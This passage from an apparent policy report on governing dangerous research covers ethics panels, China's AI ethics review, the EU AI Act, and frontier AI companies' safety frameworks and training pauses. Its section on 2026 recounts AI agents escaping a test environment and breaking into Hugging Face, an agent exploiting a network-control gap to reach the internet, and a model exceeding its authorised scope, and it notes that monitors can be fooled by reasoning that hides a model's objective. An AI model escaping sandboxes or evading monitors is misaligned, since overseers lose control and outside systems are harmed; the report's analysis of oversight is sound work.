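Applicants submit a statement of one to several pages with their proposal. In the first part, they describe the project's risks to the society it targets, to groups within that society and to the rest of the world. In the second, they set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design applies them. They are asked to imagine that someone else builds on the work, or that a company outside their control copies it. The founders added the second part because early applicants tended to name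 a risk and argue it was unlikely.

The institute judges the proposals on scientific merit and sends the panel the ones it wants to fund. At least two professors read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one from a complementary discipline, and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases. It then clears each project or asks the researchers to respond, which can take several rounds. The panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

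In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It required a response from all six large projects and from ten of the seed projects, three of which went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41.

The panel's most common concern about the seed projects was harm to particular groups, which it raised for 11 of them. Dual use and the failure to involve a wide enough range of people in the design each came up in eight. The panel raised at least one issue that the applicants had missed in 26 of the 35 projects.

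Bernstein and colleagues describe three cases that show more clearly how strict the panel was. In one, a team wanted to build AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers and whether a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team promised to design for a classroom with a teacher present, test the system on diverse groups and work with experts in educational equity.

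Another team proposed a model that measures stress at work, which an oppressive employer or government could use for surveillance. After discussing the risk with the panel, the researchers promised to explain the privacy features of their design in every paper from the project. These explanations might influence other developers, but they wouldn't stop an employer from leaving the features out.

The remaining case is the closest to this report's subject. Researchers who wanted to analyse remote-sensing data for environmental purposes acknowledged that authoritarian states might use their models for mass surveillance. They argued that such states already had the data to build their own models, and promised to work only on sustainability applications. Panel members objected that naming a malicious use does nothing to prevent it and suggested further steps, but approved the project without requiring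 a reply.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey afterwards. Of the respondents, 58 per cent said the review had influenced their project's design, rising to 67 per cent among those the panel had asked to respond. All were willing to go through the review again, although 37 per cent of those it had not asked to respond would do so only if they had to. Of 16 grantees interviewed, four could name a concrete change they had made, and one of these had rebuilt the project's main research question around privacy.

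These results are encouraging for a process meant to make researchers think, but they don't show whether it would stop dangerous work. The respondents had all received the panel's support, 12 projects didn't reply, and there was no comparison group. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and that a few had applied partly because of the review. The phrase "influenced the design" is also too vague to show how much a project changed.

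The bigger problem is that the panel never recommended refusing a proposal. At least one panel member was interested in vetoing several projects, so the absence of refusals partly reflects a choice to coach researchers instead of policing them, though perhaps no proposal deserved refusal. Researchers who were refused could also have sought funding elsewhere. Bernstein and colleagues mention this to reassure readers who worry about academic freedom, but it also makes the control easy to avoid.

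The review was also set up with other harms in mind. Bernstein and colleagues sorted the concerns that researchers and panel members raised into 14 categories, and none was about people losing control of a capable system. The "dual use" category could include the poison-searching model, but only if someone on the panel knew enough chemistry to see the problem. Bernstein and colleagues also expected that reviewing 100 or 400 proposals instead of 40 would require changes, such as having staff or graduate students screen them first, and a hurried first reader might miss an unusual danger.

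### China's compulsory reviews

China requires ethics review by regulation, so the requirement doesn't depend on grant funding. The *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, partially translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, set out the general rules of 2023. Every organisation that undertakes ethically problematic research must have a review committee. Topics that need review include editing human germ cells, AI models that can manipulate public opinion, and highly autonomous systems that could endanger life.

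In spring 2026, ten Chinese government bodies led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology added detailed measures for AI. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) describes them as the country's first dedicated regulations of this kind. The measures apply to research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies that do AI work must set up committees with experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law.

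Suppose an engineer at a Chinese company wants to develop software that adjusts patients' medication without waiting for a doctor. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, she must send her committee a plan covering the algorithm, the sources of data and money, the intended users and the testing methods. She must also assess the ethical risks and explain how she would handle an emergency. At least five committee members meet to review the plan, and they must approve it, approve it with changes or reject it within 30 days of accepting the application, or longer in complex cases. If she objects to the decision, she has three working days to appeal.

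Her project would probably need a further stage, because it appears to fall on a list of work that requires expert re-examination. The list has three entries:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health.

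After her committee approves the project, her company applies to the provincial authorities, who assemble a group of experts. (Companies owned by the central government apply to a ministry instead.) The experts check whether the committee's opinion was reasonable and followed the rules, and reply within 30 days. The committee then makes the final decision based on their reply. It must normally check on listed projects at least every six months and on others at least every 12 months. It can suspend or end a project if the risks change.

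A project that poses no more risk than daily life can go through a simplified review by two committee members. If either has doubts, the full committee reviews the project.

The most unusual provision requires researchers with no employer to take their projects to an ethics review and service centre, which local authorities and government departments may set up. Companies whose own committees can't review a project adequately can use the centres too. The provision formally covers the researcher with a thousand dollars and no university whom Yampolskiy and Fox's proposal left out, but she still has to know about the rule, decide that her project might pose an ethical risk, and apply. The measures don't oblige the company that rents her the chips to ask whether she has applied.

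The measures also include an exemption from expert re-examination that could matter for large developers. An AI activity may qualify if it already needs registration, filing or approval under China's rules for generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and those rules include ethical requirements. This avoids duplication, but some of the most capable public chatbots could skip review by outside experts. The scrutiny they receive would then depend on a procedure designed for releasing services to the public, which happens after the developer has trained the model.

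Reviewers must consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. The detailed criteria don't mention weapons, cyber-attacks or the automation of AI research, though a committee could still raise these under the general instruction to balance risks against benefits. The list of high-risk work would not clearly require outside experts to review the poison-searching model, because the model neither shapes public opinion nor makes decisions for anyone. The concern with public opinion reflects political priorities as well as safety. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* summarises an earlier draft as requiring committees to confirm that technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party.

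The measures create no penalties of their own. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* explains that officials must rely on existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. A developer who skips the review but breaks no data or security rule may therefore face little punishment, depending on how officials read those laws. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European organisations, expects compliance to become more important for access to the Chinese market. Losing that access might worry a company more than a fine, but it would matter little to someone with no product to sell.

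Evidence of how the system works is limited. In May 2026 the ministry announced a pilot programme running from 1 June to 30 November. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* reports that each participating province nominates one or two cities and must carry out at least three expert reviews. The ministry monitors progress monthly, and successful regions can expect recognition and funding. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives the risks of algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as the reasons for the programme.

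The ministry confirmed at a press conference in late August that it was organising reviews in several cities. *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (姜, 2026), a short news report, gives no number of projects, changes or refusals. Without the number of refusals, we cannot know whether committees are stopping anything. Three expert reviews per province would be enough to test the paperwork but too few to estimate how often the experts overlook a danger.

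### The European Union's research exemption

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mainly regulates AI that is sold or put into use. Article 2 exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A separate exemption covers AI for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company is responsible for it.

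A Chinese university therefore needs approval before it starts work that poses an ethical risk. The Act does not require this of a European university, though the university's own ethics committee or a funder such as Horizon Europe may insist on a review. The EU's lawmakers wanted to protect scientific freedom and avoid burdening researchers whose systems might never be used outside the laboratory. This approach is sensible for most software, because the harm comes from its use.

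It fits less well where the danger arises earlier, as it might when a company uses AI agents to speed up its own research. The Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, but its preamble excludes models that a developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could therefore automate much of its research before any regulator had reason under the Act to examine it.

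### Two projects that review failed to stop

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already prohibited this use of edited embryos. Investigators in Guangdong province found that He had raised the money himself, deliberately evaded supervision and used a forged ethics certificate. The hospital named on the certificate said its ethics committee had never met to discuss the project.

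This was a failure of coverage, since the project never reached the committee. Anyone who relied on the certificate could have discovered the forgery by calling the hospital. Several foreign scientists knew something of He's plans but did not alert the authorities. The project became public when a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found its entry in a Chinese register of clinical trials. He wanted recognition, so he left evidence that a more secretive researcher would have hidden.

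In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. The sentence may well deter others, but it came more than a year after the twins were born. China's 2023 review rules include editing human germ cells among their topics.

In the University of Zurich case, by contrast, an ethics committee saw the plan and had doubts. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers secretly posted AI-written comments in *Change My View*, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, to find out how persuasive a language model could be in real debates. Some of the AI accounts used false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from past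 posts so that the argument could be tailored to that person.

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, after the researchers had told them about it. The university then said that its committee had considered the project a year earlier and called it exceptionally challenging. The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and respect the platform's rules. The forum's rules barred undisclosed AI-written comments, but the researchers could go ahead because the committee's opinions were only recommendations. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched to personalised arguments partway through without consulting the committee again.

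So the committee recognised at least part of the problem but had no power to act on it. After the publicity, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said its committee would review such projects more strictly, and the researchers agreed not to publish. They had already posted well over a thousand comments. Deceiving forum users is the kind of harm that human-subjects boards know best, so this case was a relatively easy test for them.

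### How consistently boards decide

Even boards with real power may reach different decisions about the same study. In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, Green and colleagues (2006) reported submitting a single study to the boards of 43 US veterans' clinics. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Since the study was the same everywhere, most of the variation must have come from the boards and their local circumstances.

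GAO reported a more direct test in 2009. Its investigators invented a company and a surgical gel, wrote a plan for trying the gel on patients, and sent it to three private IRBs. Two rejected the plan, and the third approved it unanimously. The sample was tiny and not random. But this is one of the few tests in which investigators knew in advance that the proposal was bad, so it measures detection more directly than any survey of researchers' satisfaction. Someone could test an AI review board the same way, by including a disguised version of the poison-searching model among its ordinary proposals.

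*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found plenty of evidence that American boards are inconsistent and little on whether they protect participants. The evidence on the Stanford panel has the same gap. Bernstein and colleagues thought that different panel members would probably show similar levels of concern about a proposal, but had not tested whether they would raise the same issues.

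Inconsistency between boards does the most harm when researchers can choose their board. Suppose each board has an 80 per cent chance of catching a certain dangerous project, independently of the others. If a researcher can try three boards in turn and needs only one approval, the chance that all three catch the project falls to 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. China's 2026 measures contain no rule against taking a rejected project to another service centre. A shared register of refusals would remove much of the advantage of reapplying, provided that each board had to consult it before approving anything.

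## Review inside AI companies and government agencies

University boards review very little of the work on the most capable AI models, because companies do most of it with their own staff and money. China requires those companies to form ethics committees. In the US, a training run mostly gets whatever review the company has set up, so the reviewers and the person who decides whether to go ahead usually work for the company that wants to do the run.

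### How a developer reviews its own models

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Most of the leading ones have published a safety framework, which sets out the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model acquires them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean firm Naver.

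Suppose a company is training a model that is becoming good at finding flaws in software. The company first pre-trains the model to predict text, as described earlier. It then uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program and training makes successful attempts more likely. Staff test the model and compare the results with a capability threshold, a written description of the ability at which they think a model needs stronger safeguards. If the model is close to the threshold, they propose safeguards, such as tighter security around its parameters or filters that block dangerous requests. An internal safety group advises on whether these are enough, and an executive or committee decides.

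The tests may come late in a model's development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before a new model's first external release, and lighter checks on later versions when a round of training is complete. Staff may test more often, but the framework doesn't require tests at any fixed point during a training run.

Applying thresholds also takes a lot of judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research (Anthropic, 2026). But it conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage work.

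Anthropic has also checked whether it follows its own rules. In 2024 it found that it had finished one set of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged these lapses harmless, and then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The lapses were minor, but Anthropic was judging its own compliance with rules it could relax.

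### Who can stop a training run

Most framework rules apply to releases, which is enough if the danger comes from customers misusing a finished model. But if a model could break out of its test environment or speed up AI research inside the company, someone must be able to stop the work before there is anything to release.

OpenAI has the most explicit rules for internal review. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before a model with "High" capability is released. Models with "Critical" capability also need safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release them. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, but *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves final decisions to the company's leadership. A board committee oversees the process.

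Since August 2026, less senior staff have also had a role. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch the company's more capable models as they train and use tools. If a monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the burden of proof is on those who want to continue. But the teams can only act on what the monitors detect. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that a model's written reasoning, which the monitors partly rely on, doesn't always reflect the model's actual objective.

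By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, so it is unclear how many it reviews.

Anthropic made its strongest promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023. It would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2025 version promised only that, if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the pledge to pause and relied instead on published safety goals and regular Risk Reports.

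People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant thought it would have been odd for earlier descriptions of such policies to mention delaying development "if needed" if they meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Others pointed out that the early texts always had escape clauses and relied on government action for the long term. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Any company can do that, but the 2023 policy mattered because outsiders could tell from it when Anthropic would have to pause.

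The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a partial replacement. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Since April, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs the Trust's approval. This gives the trustees better information but not the power to halt training. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy through channels that Anthropic expanded in February, with protection against retaliation.

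Google DeepMind's rules give the least protection during training. If a model reaches a threshold for misuse, the company must show that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable before releasing the model externally, but not before training it further. For models that greatly accelerate AI research, the company must also show this before high-risk internal use, but again not before further development. Security rules do apply to further training. The company should protect the model's parameters at a recommended level, but it can accept less if it judges its existing security adequate.

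Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves deployment decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying it. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) names a Launch Review forum that approves model releases. Neither document names anyone who can stop a training run. Google DeepMind may well have such a person, but outsiders can't check whether that person did the job. An outside critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tougher security levels but calls the governance section "thin" and finds limited accountability to outsiders.

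### What stopped work in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI's monitoring failed mainly because it didn't cover enough. It had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest reinforcement learning runs, which OpenAI considered riskiest, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that nobody was monitoring the model involved.

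OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then let projects resume one at a time. It also paused RL training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August. It was responding both to the break-in and to early test results, which suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 7 August OpenAI began treating Astra as if it might have reached that threshold. Review therefore contributed to the August pause, but we can't tell whether the test results would have led to one without the break-in.

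OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running it. The precautions were also incomplete, and on 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the network controls and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. An incident had again forced the decision, about a month after the company described its new controls.

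Review had its clearest success when OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the model had failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI has since cited Astra as a model it held back because meeting its safety standards would take more time. The company found the problem before releasing the model but after training it.

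On 28 September, eight days after the second incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that review should happen earlier, with structured safety documentation required before a company continues any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI called full safety cases "aspirational" because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By mid-November it had introduced a version of them. OpenAI both writes its safety cases and decides whether to accept them, whereas in the nuclear industry a regulator can reject one.

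Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had decided to require better alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and security than it then had. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said that no safety incident had caused the delay, that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and that Anthropic would extend the pause if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Smaller-scale research continued, so the delay will set Anthropic back by somewhat less than six weeks.

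This is the best evidence that review can work ahead of time, but it comes almost entirely from the company. Outsiders don't know which standard the model would have failed, or whether the run would have been ready to start in November anyway.

### Reviewers who need the company to succeed

Executives who decide whether to stop a run have a conflict of interest, because stopping loses time to competitors, disappoints investors and may turn out to have been based on a mistaken view of the danger. OpenAI said that its pause hurt its competitive position and that it didn't know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after listing on Nasdaq in an offering that raised $81.3 billion. A delay so soon after a listing is more convincing because it hurts the company, but a listed company will also face more pressure not to repeat it.

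Competitors' models can affect a company's risk assessment. Under Google DeepMind's framework, staff may count the existence of similarly capable public models with weak safeguards as a reason to think a release adds little risk. This is logical for a single release, since a criminal could use the other model. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

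One reply is to bring in outsiders. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts who get access similar to an employee's. OpenAI announced its own arrangement in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what the four organisations will do:

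- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest RL run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish what it finds.

Depending on the task, the four reviewers can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers. This should considerably improve detection, because an outsider who sees only the finished model can't tell which warnings staff ignored during development. It helps less with enforcement, because the reviewers investigate and report while OpenAI's leadership still makes the decisions. Publishing their findings could embarrass the company into stopping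 if it happens early enough.

The evaluators also depend on AI companies for access to models. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and a way to settle disputes, which should help. But Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that METR has received computing credits from the laboratories it works with, and that organisations without such a relationship often can't get full access to models. Evaluators may worry that they won't be invited back if they are too critical.

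On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, but it has had some effect, since OpenAI presented its embedded assessments partly as a way of meeting its commitments.

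Amodei and OpenAI's leaders now want more than this. Amodei proposes federal legislation under which companies would assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally, and a regulator could ban a release. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they did not say how anyone would enforce the limits. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's published values come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

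The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic tries to lead by example on safety, but encourages competitors to race by racing to build superintelligence itself. He thinks its example isn't worth encouraging that race if it still falls far short of what safety requires.

### What the state laws add, and whom they miss

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The framework must cover the risks of using a model inside the company, which the EU's AI Act largely does not address. In response, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines risk to include severe harm from developing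 and storing a model as well as from deploying it.

The law makes a company's voluntary commitments enforceable, but the company still decides what they are. A developer can comply by doing very little if that is all its framework promises, and it can change an inconvenient framework as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial compared with the sum Anthropic raised in November. A lawsuit may worry a company more. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The court has not yet tested that figure, but if it is roughly right, OpenAI's internal review missed or tolerated far more than the public knew.

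New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and comes into force on 1 January 2027. Illinois SB 315 adds audits, whereas California's law only requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether its managers overruled the safety staff. It is harder to judge whether the promised tests were good enough, and an auditor who checks only compliance won't do so.

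These laws target the largest companies. California defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and requires it to publish a framework only if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. The ten-billion-parameter model in the first section's example used about 1/1,700 of that compute. At the rental price in that example, a training run at the threshold would cost about $140 million.

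The thresholds therefore leave out university groups, most start-ups and almost everyone who builds a specialised model in biology or chemistry. The chemist with the poison-searching model has no duties under California's law, and neither does her employer if it has never trained a very large model. A graduate student who fine-tunes a downloaded model for $8 is also far below the $500 million revenue threshold. Legislators had good reason to spare small developers the paperwork, and for now the largest models probably carry most of the risk of losing control, but size is a much worse guide to the risk of misuse of narrow models.

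A federal law could go further, but the president opposes binding rules. Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, pointed out after the November elections that Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto. He thought narrower measures, such as better security for model parameters, could pass sooner. He also suggested that Congress question company staff under oath, including about safety test results too embarrassing to publish.

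### When the government is the researcher

Governments also develop dangerous AI systems or pay contractors to do so. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, covers autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

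Suppose a contractor wants to build a drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself. The department's top officials for policy and for research, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the project before formal development begins. Senior officials must approve the drone again before the armed forces can use it. They check, among other things, that it can limit its attacks to a set time and area, that testers have tried it in realistic conditions, and that lawyers have reviewed it under the laws of war. On paper, this is stricter than the three companies' frameworks, because someone outside the project team must approve the work before it starts.

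The directive has large gaps, however. Some defensive systems, such as those that protect ships or bases from incoming missiles under human supervision, don't need the senior review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so it doesn't cover an AI agent built to break into an enemy's networks, even though cyberattacks were the capability that most alarmed AI companies in 2026. A model that only recommends targets to a person isn't an autonomous weapon either, even if that person rarely disagrees with it.

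Outsiders can't easily judge how well the review works. Congress has required reports on the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons, but the public generally can't see which proposals officials refused or changed. Officials have good reason for secrecy, since an enemy could exploit a published account of a weapon's failures, but secrecy would also hide a review that approves everything.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests companies' models before release under voluntary agreements. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic go back to the Biden administration, and in May 2026 it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. As a civilian body, it could share its findings with the public and other researchers.

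In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on model testing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The centre kept testing models internally. Officials had also made it take down the May announcement, and in April the White House had asked the centre's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days into the job. Some of those involved saw the change as an attempt by national-security officials to gain more control over testing.

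Security agencies know a lot about cyberattacks, and companies may show them things they wouldn't show a civilian office. But an intelligence agency has its own conflict of interest when it tests a model's ability to break into networks, because it may also want to use that ability. Hatheway noted that the kind of review the White House was considering in May would not necessarily block a release. If the results are also secret, a company could release a model that government testers considered dangerous without its customers or competitors finding out.

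## Publication norms: limiting what researchers release

Publication norms apply later than funding conditions and review boards, when researchers have a result and must decide what to share. They matter most when the earlier controls missed the project, or when nobody could tell the work was dangerous until it succeeded. A scientist who already has money and approval may still want the credit and career prospects that come from publishing, which gives journals and colleagues some influence over what she reveals.

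### What researchers can hold back

Researchers can limit a release in several ways:

- Withholding: they keep the result to themselves indefinitely.
- Delay: they publish everything, but later than they could have.
- Redaction: they publish the finding but leave out details that others would need to repeat it.
- Staged release: they release weaker versions first and stronger ones once they have seen how people use them.
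- Controlled access: they keep a model on their own computers and answer users' requests through an online service, or share data only with people they have checked.
- Impact statements: they describe the possible harms in the paper itself, which informs readers but restricts nothing.

A trained model is the easiest research output to protect, because someone who has read the paper must still steal the parameters or pay for a training run. Staged release and controlled access both depend on this. A method, such as a laboratory protocol or a program for training a model, is harder to protect because it may fit on a few pages and a skilled reader can often work out a missing step. Redacting a step delays such a reader by roughly the time it takes to work it out.

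An idea is the hardest thing to hold back, especially once others know that it works. Suppose ten approaches to a problem look equally promising, only one works, and each takes a year to test. A team that tries them in random order will need five and a half years on average. A rumour about which one worked cuts this to a year, even if it includes no details. Just knowing that somebody has succeeded also helps, because the team can then persuade a funder to pay for the search. If several groups are close to the same idea, one group's silence does little to keep the others from finding it.

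### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry in 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons split or transform atoms that then release more neutrons. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the participants' papers and interviews, Szilard patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The idea of scientific secrecy was foreign to leading British physicists. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was considering then.

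In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons can split uranium. Physicists then needed to find out whether each split, or fission, released enough new neutrons to keep a reaction going. Szilard, by then in New York, urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" By mid-March 1939, experiments by Fermi, by Szilard and by Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had shown that fission releases neutrons. Fermi believed publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted that his colleagues could outvote him and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers.

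Szilard's circle then cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record who had been first but delay printing. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a competing group in Washington promised to take part, and Niels Bohr agreed to go along despite doubting that it would work.

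Joliot refused to keep his findings secret. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and thought a bomb was many years away. He also worried that if others published first, his group would struggle to raise money for nuclear power. A news release had wrongly stated that Americans had already announced the same discovery, so it seemed to be public already. As far as he knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Fermi had written to him two days after Szilard's first letter without mentioning secrecy.

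The scheme failed because of a single refusal, though nearly every relevant laboratory had accepted it. The Columbia physicists gave up and published. In April the French group reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

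Physicists became more willing to withhold results after the war began. In early 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. That spring he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. In June, however, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of that process without seeing its connection to weapons. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

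Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then used his position on a National Academy of Sciences committee to propose that journal editors send him papers related to fission before publication. His committee would circulate the sensitive ones to a limited number of scientists and eventually publish them with their original dates. France was falling to the German army at the time, and the editors agreed. Within weeks American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive fission research, with no government involvement. APS News (2024) reports that when the journal was finally ready to print papers from this period, its editor gave the president of the American Physical Society a list of 18 items and a chance to stop them. The list included two papers on plutonium, the first of which had reached the journal in January 1941.

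Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he needed agreement from a few editors rather than from every laboratory. He also protected authors' claims to have been first, and the people he asked feared the same enemy.

### Did the secrecy mislead Germany?

The most dramatic claim about this episode concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, is much easier to obtain than heavy water, the main alternative. In spring 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper, but he complied when George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request.

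In January 1941, the German physicist Walther Bothe measured much higher neutron absorption in graphite than Fermi had. Germany abandoned graphite and pursued heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart suggested that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth make a strong case against this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They went back to captured German reports and recalculated both sides' measurements with modern data. Physicists express absorption as a cross section, which is larger when a material captures more neutrons. Bothe's value for the best German industrial graphite was 9.2 millibarns, and the corrected value is about 7.7. The recalculated value for the graphite in the first American reactor is 4.1. Most of the difference between the German and American values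 was real, because the German graphite contained much more boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly.

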